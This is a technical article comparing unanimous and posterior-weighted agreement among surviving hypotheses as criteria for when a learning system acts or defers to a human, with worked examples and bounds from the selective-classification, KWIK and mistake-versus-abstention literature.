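# Unanimous versus posterior-weighted agreement as criteria for acting without deferral

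## What are the two criteria for acting without deferral?

A machine learning system infers rules from examples, but several rules usually fit the same examples, and they may give different answers in a new situation. The system can then act or defer to a human. Unanimity and posterior-weighted agreement are two criteria for deciding which to do. Under unanimity, the system acts only when all the rules that fit the examples give the same answer. Under posterior-weighted agreement, it acts when rules that together carry most of the probability give the same answer, even if a few improbable rules give a different one. Posterior weighting requires less human attention than unanimity but allows more errors. The choice between them matters most where a single wrong action does lasting damage and human attention is scarce.

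### Why data leave several hypotheses standing

A hypothesis here is a candidate rule or model that specifies which action is correct, or how likely each outcome is, in every situation. Data can test it only in the situations they cover. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retells an old parable that illustrates this. The US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well after so little training that researchers grew suspicious. Every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of an American tank from a cloudy one, and the network was sorting by brightness. "Sort by tank" and "sort by brightness" fit those pictures equally well, so separating them would require a different kind of picture, such as one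 of an American tank in sunshine.

The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with all the data seen so far. The disagreement region is the set of situations in which at least two of these hypotheses lead to different actions. Outside this region, the action is the same whichever hypothesis in the version space is true.

A system can often act well before it has found the true rule. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) gives the example of a program that translates phrases into database queries. Suppose the program has seen translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Four word-by-word dictionaries fit these examples, because either "cities" or "in" could mean city, and either "area" or "of" could mean area. All four translate the new phrase "area of Ohio" identically,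 but they would disagree on a phrase that used "of" without "area".

How often this happens depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. If the designer includes every possible rule, then for each surviving rule and each new situation, another surviving rule differs only in its answer to that situation. With ten new situations and two possible actions, 1,024 combinations of answers survive and split 512 to 512 on each situation, so the system would never act on anything new. A narrower set of hypotheses brings more agreement but may leave out the true one. In the tank example, if every hypothesis were about brightness, the version space could be unanimous and wrong. Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has a prior above zero.

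A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the data, and its posterior is its probability after updating on the data. Realizability requires that the prior weight of the true hypothesis, written w*, be greater than 0. The designer can also use weights to address the difficulty, by keeping a large set of hypotheses but counting the improbable ones less.

### The two criteria stated formally

Deferral means handing the decision to a human or another trusted source and using the answer as data. Researchers also call this querying, abstaining, or outputting "I don't know". Coverage is the share of situations in which the system acts without deferring.

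Let H be a finite or countable set of deterministic hypotheses, so that each h in H assigns one action h(x) to every situation x. Each has a prior weight w(h) > 0, and the weights sum to one. The data are pairs (x₁, a₁), …, (xₙ, aₙ) of a situation and its correct action. The version space is

V = { h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i }.

A deterministic hypothesis either fits an observation or does not. Bayes' rule therefore does nothing except delete the misfits and rescale the rest:

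p(h) = w(h) / Σ w(g), summing over all g in V, if h is in V; p(h) = 0 otherwise.

The relative weights of hypotheses in the version space therefore come from the prior alone. If one hypothesis starts with fifty times the weight of another and both remain consistent with the data after a million observations, it still has fifty times the weight.

Write S(a, x) for the total posterior weight of the hypotheses in V that recommend action a in situation x. The two criteria are then:

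- **Unanimity:** take action a in x if h(x) = a for every h in V. Otherwise defer.
- **Posterior threshold:** take action a in x if S(a, x) ≥ 1 − δ. Otherwise defer.

The dissent tolerance δ is the largest share of the posterior that may disagree without causing a deferral. It should be below one half so that at most one action can qualify.

The two rules give the same decisions when δ is small enough. Let m be the smallest posterior weight of any hypothesis in V, and suppose δ < m. If any hypothesis in V disagrees with action a, support for a is at most 1 − m, which is less than 1 − δ, so both rules defer. If none disagrees, support is 1 and both rules act. Once δ reaches m, the threshold rule acts even when the only hypothesis that disagrees is the lightest one. If V is infinite, the weights must shrink towards zero to sum to one, so there is no smallest weight and the argument fails for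 every positive δ.

The value of m can also rise over time but never falls, because whenever an answer eliminates some hypotheses, the posterior weights of the rest grow in proportion. A threshold that allowed some disagreement among hypotheses early on may therefore require unanimity later, even if δ stays the same.

Under unanimity, coverage equals one minus the probability of the disagreement region. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states this relation for a learner that faces cases one at a time. The threshold rule covers at least as much, because any unanimous situation also meets the threshold.

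### A delivery robot with five hypotheses

Suppose a robot carries supplies across hospital grounds. All its past deliveries ran over clear, level, wide paving, and the staff approved every one. At each new stretch of ground, the robot can cross, take the long way round, or defer. The data are consistent with five hypotheses about where crossing is right.

| Crossing is right wherever… | Posterior weight | Case A: clear paved path | Case B: paved path with a thin oxygen hose across it | Case C: level lawn |
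|---|---|---|---|---|
| the wheels can grip | 0.50 | cross | cross | cross |
| the ground is level | 0.30 | cross | cross | cross |
| the ground is paved | 0.15 | cross | cross | go round |
| a wheelchair could still pass | 0.04 | cross | cross | cross |
| the wheels would break nothing | 0.01 | cross | go round | cross |

Support for crossing is 1.00 in case A, 0.99 in case B and 0.85 in case C. Under unanimity, the robot can act only in A. Under a 95% threshold (δ = 0.05), it can act in A and B but must defer in C. This threshold would also let it act if the 0.04 hypothesis did not support crossing, or if neither the 0.04 nor the 0.01 hypothesis did, because their combined weight equals δ. To make the threshold rule match unanimity here, the designer would have to set δ below 0.01.

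Suppose the 0.01 hypothesis is true and the robot meets the hose. Under unanimity, the robot defers and someone tells it to go round. That answer rules out the other four hypotheses, which held 99% of the posterior, so the robot never needs to ask again. Under the 95% threshold, the robot drives over the hose and crushes it. Because the robot only gets an answer when it defers, the true hypothesis stays at 0.01 and the robot will drive over the next hose too, unless somebody reports the damage and the report enters the data.

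If the 0.01 hypothesis is false, the unanimity criterion makes the robot ask one needless question. The answer rules out that hypothesis, the other weights rise slightly (0.50 becomes about 0.505), and the robot crosses hoses without asking from then on. The robot's posterior favors this case 99 to 1. Neither criterion addresses whether avoiding one question is worth a 1% chance of cutting off someone's oxygen, since both count or weigh hypotheses without factoring in how much harm a mistake would do.

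In Case C, both rules require deferral at the lawn. If the staff approve the crossing, the hypothesis with weight 0.15 is ruled out and the remaining weights are rescaled. The combined weight of the two least likely remaining hypotheses then rises from 0.05 to about 0.059. If both disagreed with an action, the 95% threshold would now require deferral, although it would not have done so before the rescaling.

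### Several rules go by the name "posterior-weighted"

The posterior threshold is the simplest way to weight agreement by probability, and the most directly comparable with unanimity. Other rules could also be called posterior-weighted. Top-set unanimity requires agreement among all the hypotheses with high posterior weight and ignores the rest. Some systems compute an uncertainty score from how much the hypotheses' predictions differ, and defer when the score passes a cut-off. Others act on the posterior average, which is the mean of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities.

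For deterministic hypotheses and a yes-or-no question, the average equals the support S(a, x), so a cut-off on the average is a posterior threshold. When hypotheses give probabilities, the two criteria can give different results. A forecast of 1% harm can come from one hypothesis of weight 0.01 that assigns harm a probability of 1, as in case B, or from five hypotheses that each assign it a probability of 1%. The average is the same, but there is a disagreement for a human to settle only in the first case.

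Unanimity also needs some adjustment for probabilistic hypotheses, because an observation rarely refutes them outright and they seldom agree exactly. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016) describes a learner with 100 experts that answers only if all the experts who have done well so far give probabilities within a small margin ε of one another. Otherwise it asks the human and scores the experts on the answer. An expert no longer has to agree with all the data, only to have done well so far, so the designer must also choose how well is well enough.

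### Where the question comes from

The threshold criterion is the older of the two. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies of classifiers that may decline to answer. Under Chow's rule for two classes and a rejection cost c, as given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers "positive" if the probability of that class exceeds 1 − c, answers "negative" if it falls below c, and rejects in between. At c = 0.2, it needs more than 80% confidence to give either answer. More generally, the classifier should reject when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting (*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, 2025).

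This closely resembles a posterior threshold with δ in place of c, but Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known. A learner with five surviving hypotheses does not know them. Its 99% is calculated from its own weights, which depend on a prior that somebody chose.

The unanimity criterion grew out of work on version spaces, which Tom Mitchell introduced in 1977. Mitchell compared the two kinds of vote using a small example in which a learner has six surviving hypotheses. When all six agree about a new case, the learner can classify it as confidently as if it had already found the true rule. When they split four to two, it can still go with the majority. If all the hypotheses were equally probable at the start, the majority's answer is the most probable one, and its share of the vote is its probability.

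Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, turned the cautious vote into a formal standard. They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces says "yes" only on true instances of a concept and "no" only on non-instances. The program can also say "I don't know". Because a program that always says "I don't know" would meet this standard, they also require the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with high probability the program says "I don't know" on at most a small fraction of cases. Their example is the tax definition of a dependent. It is acceptable for a learner not to determine whether an underage great-great-great-granddaughter counts when all the generations in between have died, but it should say "I don't know" rather than guess.

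Their method keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples and answers when all the candidates agree. They thought this "the philosophically correct way to do inductive inference", since a counterexample to one's current favourite theory may always turn up. El-Yaniv and Wiener later studied the same strategy as selective classification. They point out that the best selection rule for error-free prediction does not come from the cut-off on confidence scores that practitioners commonly use.

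Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, took up this question under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". Taylor and colleagues, who took the name from a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, pose the problem of building systems that detect when the training data leave the right answer open and query the user only when necessary. They consider a guarantee of being right 95% of the time insufficient, because they have in mind settings where even one error could be highly undesirable.

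They nonetheless discuss both approaches. One is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the system answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. The other is Bayesian classification, which keeps a probability distribution over the classifier's parameters. In the tank example, a Bayesian classifier could become properly unsure about an American tank in sunshine, provided one of its variables represented how much light levels matter. They warn that including the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

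## What does unanimity guarantee, and what does it cost?

Unanimity guarantees that a system never takes a wrong action if the true hypothesis is among those it considers and every answer it gets from a human is correct. The drawback is deferral, and how often the system defers depends heavily on the set of hypotheses. With one simple set, a system defers about 28 times in a million random cases, but with another that is hardly more complicated, it may never stop deferring.

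### The enumeration algorithm

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning for agents whose own choices determine what data they see. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network and wants the cheapest route. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. One natural set of weights fits everything it saw there and predicts a cost of 14 for both other routes. An agent that relies on those weights will take the middle route forever, although the top route costs 12.

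A more careful agent would check where all the weights that fit the data agree. If a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, even if the agent has never crossed it. The data do not determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), which lies on the top route, so the agent needs to learn about that stretch.

In the KWIK protocol, the learner faces one situation at a time and either answers or says "I don't know". Its answers must be right, and it sees the correct answer whenever it says "I don't know". The aim is to limit how often it says this, whatever situations arrive and in whatever order. For a finite set of hypotheses H and noise-free answers, Li and colleagues give the enumeration algorithm:

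1. Start with the version space V equal to H.
2. When a situation x arrives, list the actions that the hypotheses in V recommend for it.
3. If the list has one action, take it.
4. If it has more than one, defer. Then delete from V every hypothesis that did not recommend the correct action.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next situation.

If the true hypothesis h* is in H, the algorithm never takes a wrong action. Step 4 deletes only hypotheses that contradict a correct answer, so h* always stays in V. The algorithm acts only when every hypothesis in V, including h*, recommends the same action, so that action is correct.

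The algorithm defers at most |H| − 1 times. It defers only if at least two hypotheses in V disagree. They cannot both be right, so the answer removes at least one of them. V starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps h*, so at most |H| − 1 can be removed.

This proof uses no probabilities and no prior. It holds even if an adversary picks the situations, or if they depend on what the system did earlier. It does require realizability, meaning that H contains the truth. Otherwise, the algorithm can make errors that are never detected, because it receives answers only after it defers.

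The number of deferrals is often far below the limit. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 answers to predict fights in any of the 1,024 possible groups. A single answer can remove most of the pairs. If a fight breaks out in a group of five, the instigator is one of those five and the peacemaker is one of the other five, which leaves 25 pairs.

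The algorithm reaches the full |H| − 1 only if each answer removes a single hypothesis. According to Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, this can happen if, for every set of two or more surviving hypotheses, there is a situation in which exactly one of them differs from the rest.

### Learning from random examples

Many systems train on a batch of examples and receive no further answers once in use. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse unanimity in this setting under the name "consistent selective strategy". The learner gets m random examples with correct answers and then applies unanimity to new cases. Coverage is one minus the probability of the disagreement region, so how much coverage is lost depends on how fast that region shrinks as m grows.

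They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η over the choice of examples, the share of cases deferred is at most

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / m.

If a group of hypotheses disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of cases, the whole group survives training only if all m examples fall where its members agree, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2^|H| such groups, and adding up their probabilities gives the bound. With 100 hypotheses and η = 1%, about 1,480 examples guarantee 95% coverage and about 7,390 guarantee 99%.

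An ordinary learner picks one hypothesis that fits the data and always answers. The corresponding bound on its error rate has ln |H| in place of |H| ln 2, which for 100 hypotheses is 4.6 instead of 69. Unanimity requires ruling out hypotheses that are rarely wrong as well as those that are often wrong, because many hypotheses that each err in a different small set of cases can together produce a large disagreement region. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that unanimity's linear dependence on |H| is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

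Checking for unanimity by storing the whole version space may also take an exponential amount of memory, as Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*. Shortcuts exist for some sets of hypotheses, such as linear classifiers, which divide cases by a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new case to the training data first with one label and then with the other. If a line can separate the data both times, the version space is split and the system must defer.

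### Why no error-free rule can act more often

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no rule that is certain to make no errors can have higher coverage than unanimity. Suppose a rule acts in a situation x₀ where the version space is split. Under at least one surviving hypothesis, g, a different action is correct. Since g fits all the data, the rule could have seen the same data if g were true, and its action in x₀ would then be wrong.

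The theorem covers only rules that are certain to have zero error. Balsubramani notes that it does not exclude a rule that defers less and has zero error only with high probability. The proof uses a case in which g is true and the same training data come up again, but this case need not be likely. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution that spreads nearly all the probability evenly over the m training situations and leaves a little for x₀. With ten different training situations, a new sample of ten would contain each of them exactly once with a probability of at most 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,756. A rule that only had to be error-free on 99% of samples could make an error whenever this happened and still meet that standard.

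Posterior thresholds take advantage of this gap, as the 95% threshold did when the hospital robot met the oxygen hose.

### The star number

The bound in terms of |H| is useless for infinite sets of hypotheses and often too pessimistic for finite ones. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines a better measure, the star number. Take a central hypothesis h₀ and a list of situations x₁, …, xₛ. The list is a star set if, for each xᵢ, some hypothesis in H differs from h₀ in xᵢ but in no other situation on the list. The star number is the size of the largest star set, or infinity if star sets can be arbitrarily large.

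If h₀ is true and only the listed situations arise, the system needs a separate answer for each one, because an answer about x₁ doesn't rule out the hypothesis that differs from h₀ only in x₂.

Suppose every hypothesis about the robot has the form "crossing is right if the slope is below t". The star number is then 2. If the true limit is 10 degrees, any hypothesis that is wrong about a 5-degree slope is also wrong about an 8-degree one, so only the closest examples on either side of the limit matter. After n random examples, the next one falls in the disagreement region only if it is closer to the limit than every earlier example on its side. At most two of the n + 1 examples can be the closest on their side, so the probability is at most 2/(n + 1). *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) adds this up over T random examples to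 get at most 2 log T deferrals, which gives the figure of 28 in a million.

Suppose the hypotheses have the form "crossing is right if the slope is between a and b". The star number becomes infinite, because an interval can be so narrow that it contains only one of the listed situations. Hanneke and Yang show that requiring a minimum width makes the star number finite again. If situations range from 0 to 1 and every interval has a width of at least 0.1, the star number is between 20 and 22. A designer who has good reason to rule out very narrow intervals can therefore greatly reduce the number of deferrals that unanimity requires.

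The star number also bounds the loss of coverage. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, with probability at least 1 − η over m random examples, the disagreement region has probability at most a constant times (s + ln(1/η))/m, where s is the star number. Goel and colleagues explain that if s is infinite, the share of cases deferred is not guaranteed to fall towards zero for every distribution.

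That is a worst case, and coverage can be much higher on some distributions. Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which coverage is zero after any finite number of examples. They also prove a useful coverage guarantee for the same classifiers when the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

### One positive string among 2ⁿ

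The singleton class is the most extreme example of unanimity's drawback. The situations are all the strings of n bits, and exactly one string is positive. There is one hypothesis for each string, so |H| = 2ⁿ.

With n = 10, there are 1,024 strings and 1,024 hypotheses. When the first string arrives, one hypothesis labels it positive and the other 1,023 label it negative. The system defers and learns that the string is negative, which removes only the hypothesis that labelled it positive. Each new negative string has the same effect. If the positive string comes last, the system defers 1,023 times, or 2ⁿ − 1 in general. The star number is also 2ⁿ − 1, because with any singleton as the centre, each of the others differs from it on a different string. With n = 30, the system could defer more than a billion times.

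Sayedi and colleagues point out that a learner allowed one mistake never needs to defer. It answers "negative" every time until it is wrong, and that mistake reveals the positive string. They then work out how many deferrals a learner can avoid by making a given number of mistakes.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what "positive" means. Making one error to avoid 1,023 questions is acceptable if "positive" marks a spam message, but not if it marks the one command that shuts off a ventilator, because that error is the accident the system was supposed to prevent.

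Other sets of hypotheses show a similar gap. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several of n yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a learner that must never make a mistake may have to defer a number of times that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2).

### Unanimity in image classification

Neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so a version space of all possible networks would hardly ever be unanimous on a new image. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) deals with this by restricting the hypotheses. A trained network converts each image into a point in a 512-dimensional space. The hypotheses are the possible final layers, called heads, which turn that point into a class. To count as consistent, a head must classify the labelled images correctly by a set margin, which is the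 gap between the score of the right class and the next-highest score. The margins must also be Lipschitz, meaning they cannot change faster than a fixed rate from one point to another.

Suppose a labelled cat has a margin of at least 2 and the margin can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. For an image 0.3 units away, the margin for "cat" is at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8 under every consistent head, so they all classify it as a cat. Beyond 0.5 units, this labelled image no longer guarantees agreement, and the system abstains unless another labelled image does.

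Khosravani evaluated the method on the test images from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (10,000 photographs of objects and animals) and SVHN (26,032 house-number digits). The table gives the maximum share of images on which the method could certify agreement.

| Dataset and way of choosing images to label | 0.5% labelled | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy | 80.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
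| CIFAR-10, random | 51.5% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, farthest-first | 13.9% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
| SVHN, greedy | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| SVHN, random | 68.2% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| SVHN, farthest-first | 33.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

The greedy method picks images with many neighbours that no chosen image covers yet, while farthest-first picks the image farthest from those already chosen. With greedy selection, 50 labels were enough to certify about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, although the network that places the images had already trained on the dataset's separate training images.

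On SVHN, coverage under greedy selection fell from 77.9% to 60.8% as the number of labels rose. Coverage could not fall this way with a fixed set of hypotheses, because more data can only shrink the version space. Here, each new set of labels produces a newly trained head with different margins and a different maximum rate of change, so the set of hypotheses changes.

Khosravani reports that the method often had low error on the images it certified and did about as well as or better than confidence thresholds on them, though the thresholds could be set to cover more images. The certificate guarantees only that the permitted heads agree. If the true labels do not follow the assumed smoothness, the heads can all agree on the wrong class.

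### A single hypothesis can veto an action

Under unanimity, a hypothesis with weight one in a billion can block an action just as a hypothesis with weight one half can. Suppose one of the robot's hypotheses is that crossing is right everywhere except on a certain footbridge, which is actually safe. One answer from the staff would rule out this hypothesis, and the |H| − 1 limit assumes that the robot gets such an answer after every deferral.

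If no answer comes back, nothing corrects the false alarm, and the robot stops at the bridge every day. Balsubramani notes that a system trained on a batch of examples normally gets no answer, since it never sees the correct labels for the cases on which it abstained. The same can happen when a human takes over without telling the system what it should have done.

A cautious human may also never produce the relevant evidence. Li and colleagues mention a related learning model called apple tasting, in which the learner gets feedback only when it gives one particular answer, just as a taster must bite an apple to learn whether it is good. If the staff always send the robot the long way round, nobody learns whether the bridge was safe. Recording nothing leaves the veto in place. Recording the detour as the correct action is worse, because the algorithm will delete every hypothesis that recommended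 crossing, including the true one.

Even when answers are prompt and accurate, a large set of hypotheses can cause a new false alarm in every new situation, as the singletons do. Goel and colleagues describe a learner whose positive cases may lie in two separate intervals, although cases from the second almost never occur. Under unanimity, the learner abstains on every new case because it might belong to the second interval. They also present an algorithm that keeps its guarantees even if it gets no label after abstaining, but it has to know the distribution of ordinary cases in advance, and it makes some mistakes.

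### When deferral is unsafe or unavailable

The guarantee covers only the actions the system takes itself, and it assumes that nothing bad happens while a human decides. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in unfamiliar weather. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 90 metres if the driver needs three seconds to react. During that time it has to do something, such as brake or stay in its lane, which may be dangerous under some of its hypotheses. Deferral is safe only if the fallback action is acceptable under every surviving hypothesis. If every available action, including the fallback, is dangerous under at least one of them, unanimity cannot guarantee safety.

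In other settings, the learner is expected to resolve its own uncertainty. Li and colleagues' route-finding agent provisionally assumes that the unknown stretch costs nothing and tries it. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is an expensive trip, but a hospital robot should not learn about hoses by trial and error.

Human answers can also be wrong. In the enumeration algorithm, a single wrong answer permanently deletes the true hypothesis, and the guarantee no longer holds. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the true hypothesis has only about a 41% chance of surviving 89 deferrals.

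Asking repeatedly can help, but it may take many queries. Li and colleagues show that estimating the bias of a single coin to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes 738 observations under their bound. Repetition works only if the errors are independent, and a person who misunderstands the situation may give the same wrong answer every time.

The |H| − 1 limit applies to the total number of deferrals, not their timing. A system might ask 50 questions in its first week, then act alone for two years before it meets the next disputed case. Someone who knows enough to answer would still have to be available then.

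## How many deferrals does a posterior threshold save, and how many errors does it allow?

Under a posterior threshold, the limit on deferrals grows with the logarithm of 1/w*, where w* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Under unanimity, it can grow with the number of hypotheses. If w* is one in a million and the dissent tolerance is 1%, the system defers at most 1,374 times under the threshold, while unanimity among a million hypotheses could take 999,999 deferrals. But under the threshold the system can make up to three errors if it finds out about each one, and any number if it does not.

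### Deriving the two limits

Let W be the total prior weight of the hypotheses in the version space. It starts at 1 and falls whenever an answer eliminates hypotheses. For deterministic hypotheses, the enumeration algorithm's assumptions again ensure that the true one is never eliminated, so W never falls below w*.

The system defers only when every action has support below 1 − δ. Whichever action turns out to be correct, the hypotheses that recommended it hold less than a 1 − δ share of W, and only they survive. After D deferrals,

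w* ≤ W ≤ (1 − δ)ᴰ, so D ≤ ln(1/w*) / −ln(1 − δ).

The system makes an error only when the true hypothesis is in the minority it ignores, which holds at most δ of the posterior. The posterior weight of the true hypothesis is w*/W, which is at least w* because W is at most 1. If δ is smaller than w*, the true hypothesis can never be in that minority, so the system makes no errors.

If δ is larger, errors are possible. When the system learns of an error, it deletes the majority that caused it, and at most a δ share of W remains. After M such errors,

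w* ≤ W ≤ δᴹ, so M ≤ ln(1/w*) / ln(1/δ).

For w* = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, the first formula gives 13.816/0.01005, or 1,374 deferrals after rounding down. The second gives 13.816/4.605, or 3 errors.

A system cannot reach both limits, because deferrals and revealed errors both reduce the same weight, W. One error reduces W as much as 458 deferrals at the threshold. A system can therefore defer at most 916 times if it makes one error, and not at all if it makes three.

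| Dissent tolerance δ (with w* = 10⁻⁶) | Most deferrals | Most errors, if revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 131 | 6 |
| 1% | 1,374 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 13,808 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 138,148 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in δ leads to about ten times as many deferrals and prevents only a few errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with a deferral.

Like the limit for the enumeration algorithm, these limits hold for any sequence of situations. They also hold for any prior that gives the true hypothesis a weight of w*, however it distributes the remaining weight. If w* were a thousand times smaller, the limits at δ = 0.01 would rise only to 2,061 deferrals and 4 errors, but ruling out errors by setting δ below w* would require a smaller δ.

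### Errors that nobody reports

The limit on errors assumes that the system is corrected after each mistake. If it gets answers only when it defers, the limit on deferrals still holds, but the system can repeat the same error forever, like the hospital robot with the oxygen hoses.

One remedy is to defer occasionally when the threshold would allow the system to act but some hypothesis disagrees. If the robot deferred at random in 1% of these cases, it would crush an average of 99 hoses before it first asked about one and learned to go around it.

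Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) analysed this kind of random checking in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. In their example, a battery-powered device can classify a case itself or send it to an accurate model in the cloud, and it sees the correct label only if it sends the case. The device keeps every classifier that it has not yet seen make an error. If these classifiers all agree, the device uses their answer. Otherwise, it sends the case with probability p, and if it doesn't send it, it picks any answer that one of them gives.

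Some of these classifiers may abstain, and none has to be right about every case. The benchmark is the classifier that, in hindsight, made no mistakes and abstained least. Over T cases, the device can keep its mistakes to about T^μ while abstaining on about T^(1−μ) more cases than the benchmark, where the designer chooses μ. With a million cases and μ = 1/2, both numbers are around 1,000, before multiplying by a factor that grows with the number of classifiers. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on T.

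Random checking helps little if the first error is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns only by asking a mentor and never observes how risky its own actions were. The paper shows that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks about a vanishing share of situations is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

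They also give two conditions under which the agent can do better, asking less and less often while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. An action that the mentor takes in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's policy must come from a class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless.

### Counting dissenters and dropping eggs

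Sayedi and colleagues (2010) asked how few deferrals are enough if a designer is willing to accept k mistakes. Their learner sees the correct answer after every case, whether it acted or deferred. It decides whether to act by comparing the number of hypotheses in the minority with a cut-off. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, this is a posterior threshold whose δ changes as the version space shrinks.

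Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. It sets the cut-off at 1,000, the square root of a million:

1. If fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree with the majority, it follows the majority.
2. If at least 1,000 disagree, it defers. The answer eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.
3. If it makes a mistake, only the minority survives, which is fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. It then requires unanimity, which takes fewer than 1,000 further deferrals.

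The total is below 2,000. Lowering the cut-off as the version space shrinks brings this down to about √(2|H|), or 1,414.

Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about eggs. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a 100-floor building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, they would have to try every floor from the bottom up, because a break would end the experiment. With two, they can drop the first from floor 14, then 27, then 39, and so on, making each step one floor shorter. When it breaks, they use the second egg to try the floors between the last safe drop and the break, one at a time from the lowest. This takes at most 14 drops.

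A learner that may make k mistakes is like a person in the egg-drop puzzle with k + 1 eggs and a building of |H| floors. Each mistake, like a broken egg, uses up one of a limited number but leaves few possibilities. After k mistakes, the learner must be as cautious as someone with one egg left.

A learner allowed k mistakes sets its first cut-off at |H|^(k/(k+1)) and chooses a new one after each mistake. It then defers at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. With two mistakes allowed and a million hypotheses, the first cut-off is 10,000, so the learner defers at most 100 times before its first mistake. At most 10,000 hypotheses then remain, and with a cut-off of 100 the learner defers at most another 100 times before its second mistake. After that, at most 100 hypotheses remain, so it defers at most 100 more times, for a total of at most 300.

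Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, sharpened these limits. They proved that an optimal deterministic learner needs at most t mistakes and deferrals combined, where t is the largest number for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

and C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t.

| Mistakes allowed, with a million hypotheses | Deferrals that suffice (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes and deferrals combined, optimal learner (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
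|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 |

The last row is majority vote, which never defers. Each mistake at least halves the version space, so starting from a million hypotheses, it can make at most 19 mistakes.

A fixed tolerance of 1% looks wasteful next to these figures, since it allows three errors and may still need 1,374 deferrals. A learner with this tolerance and the learner with two permitted mistakes both start by ignoring minorities of up to 10,000 out of a million hypotheses. The learner with two permitted mistakes keeps that limit as the version space shrinks, whereas under a fixed 1% tolerance the limit falls to 1,000 once 100,000 hypotheses remain.

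The drawback of this saving is that the learner can act with weak support. Once the version space is down to 20,000 hypotheses, no minority can exceed 10,000, so the learner acts even on an almost even split. It will still make at most two mistakes in total. A fixed tolerance instead ensures that at least 99% of the posterior supports every action. It therefore suits a designer who cares about the risk of each action, while the changing cut-off suits one who can accept a known maximum number of mistakes.

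The figures also depend on the true hypothesis being in the set. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider the situation where some hypothesis in the set gives the correct answer in all but at most l cases. If the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, no finite number of deferrals is enough for some sets of hypotheses. This can happen even with a single hypothesis, because any case where the learner trusts it may be one of the exceptions, so the learner has to keep deferring. If the learner may make at least l mistakes, the total number of mistakes and deferrals stays finite but is larger than it would be without exceptions. With a million hypotheses, three permitted mistakes and one exception, their limit on this total is 1,087, compared with 70 when there are no exceptions.

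### The saving depends on the hypotheses

All these limits describe the worst case. How much a threshold saves in practice depends on how the hypotheses disagree.

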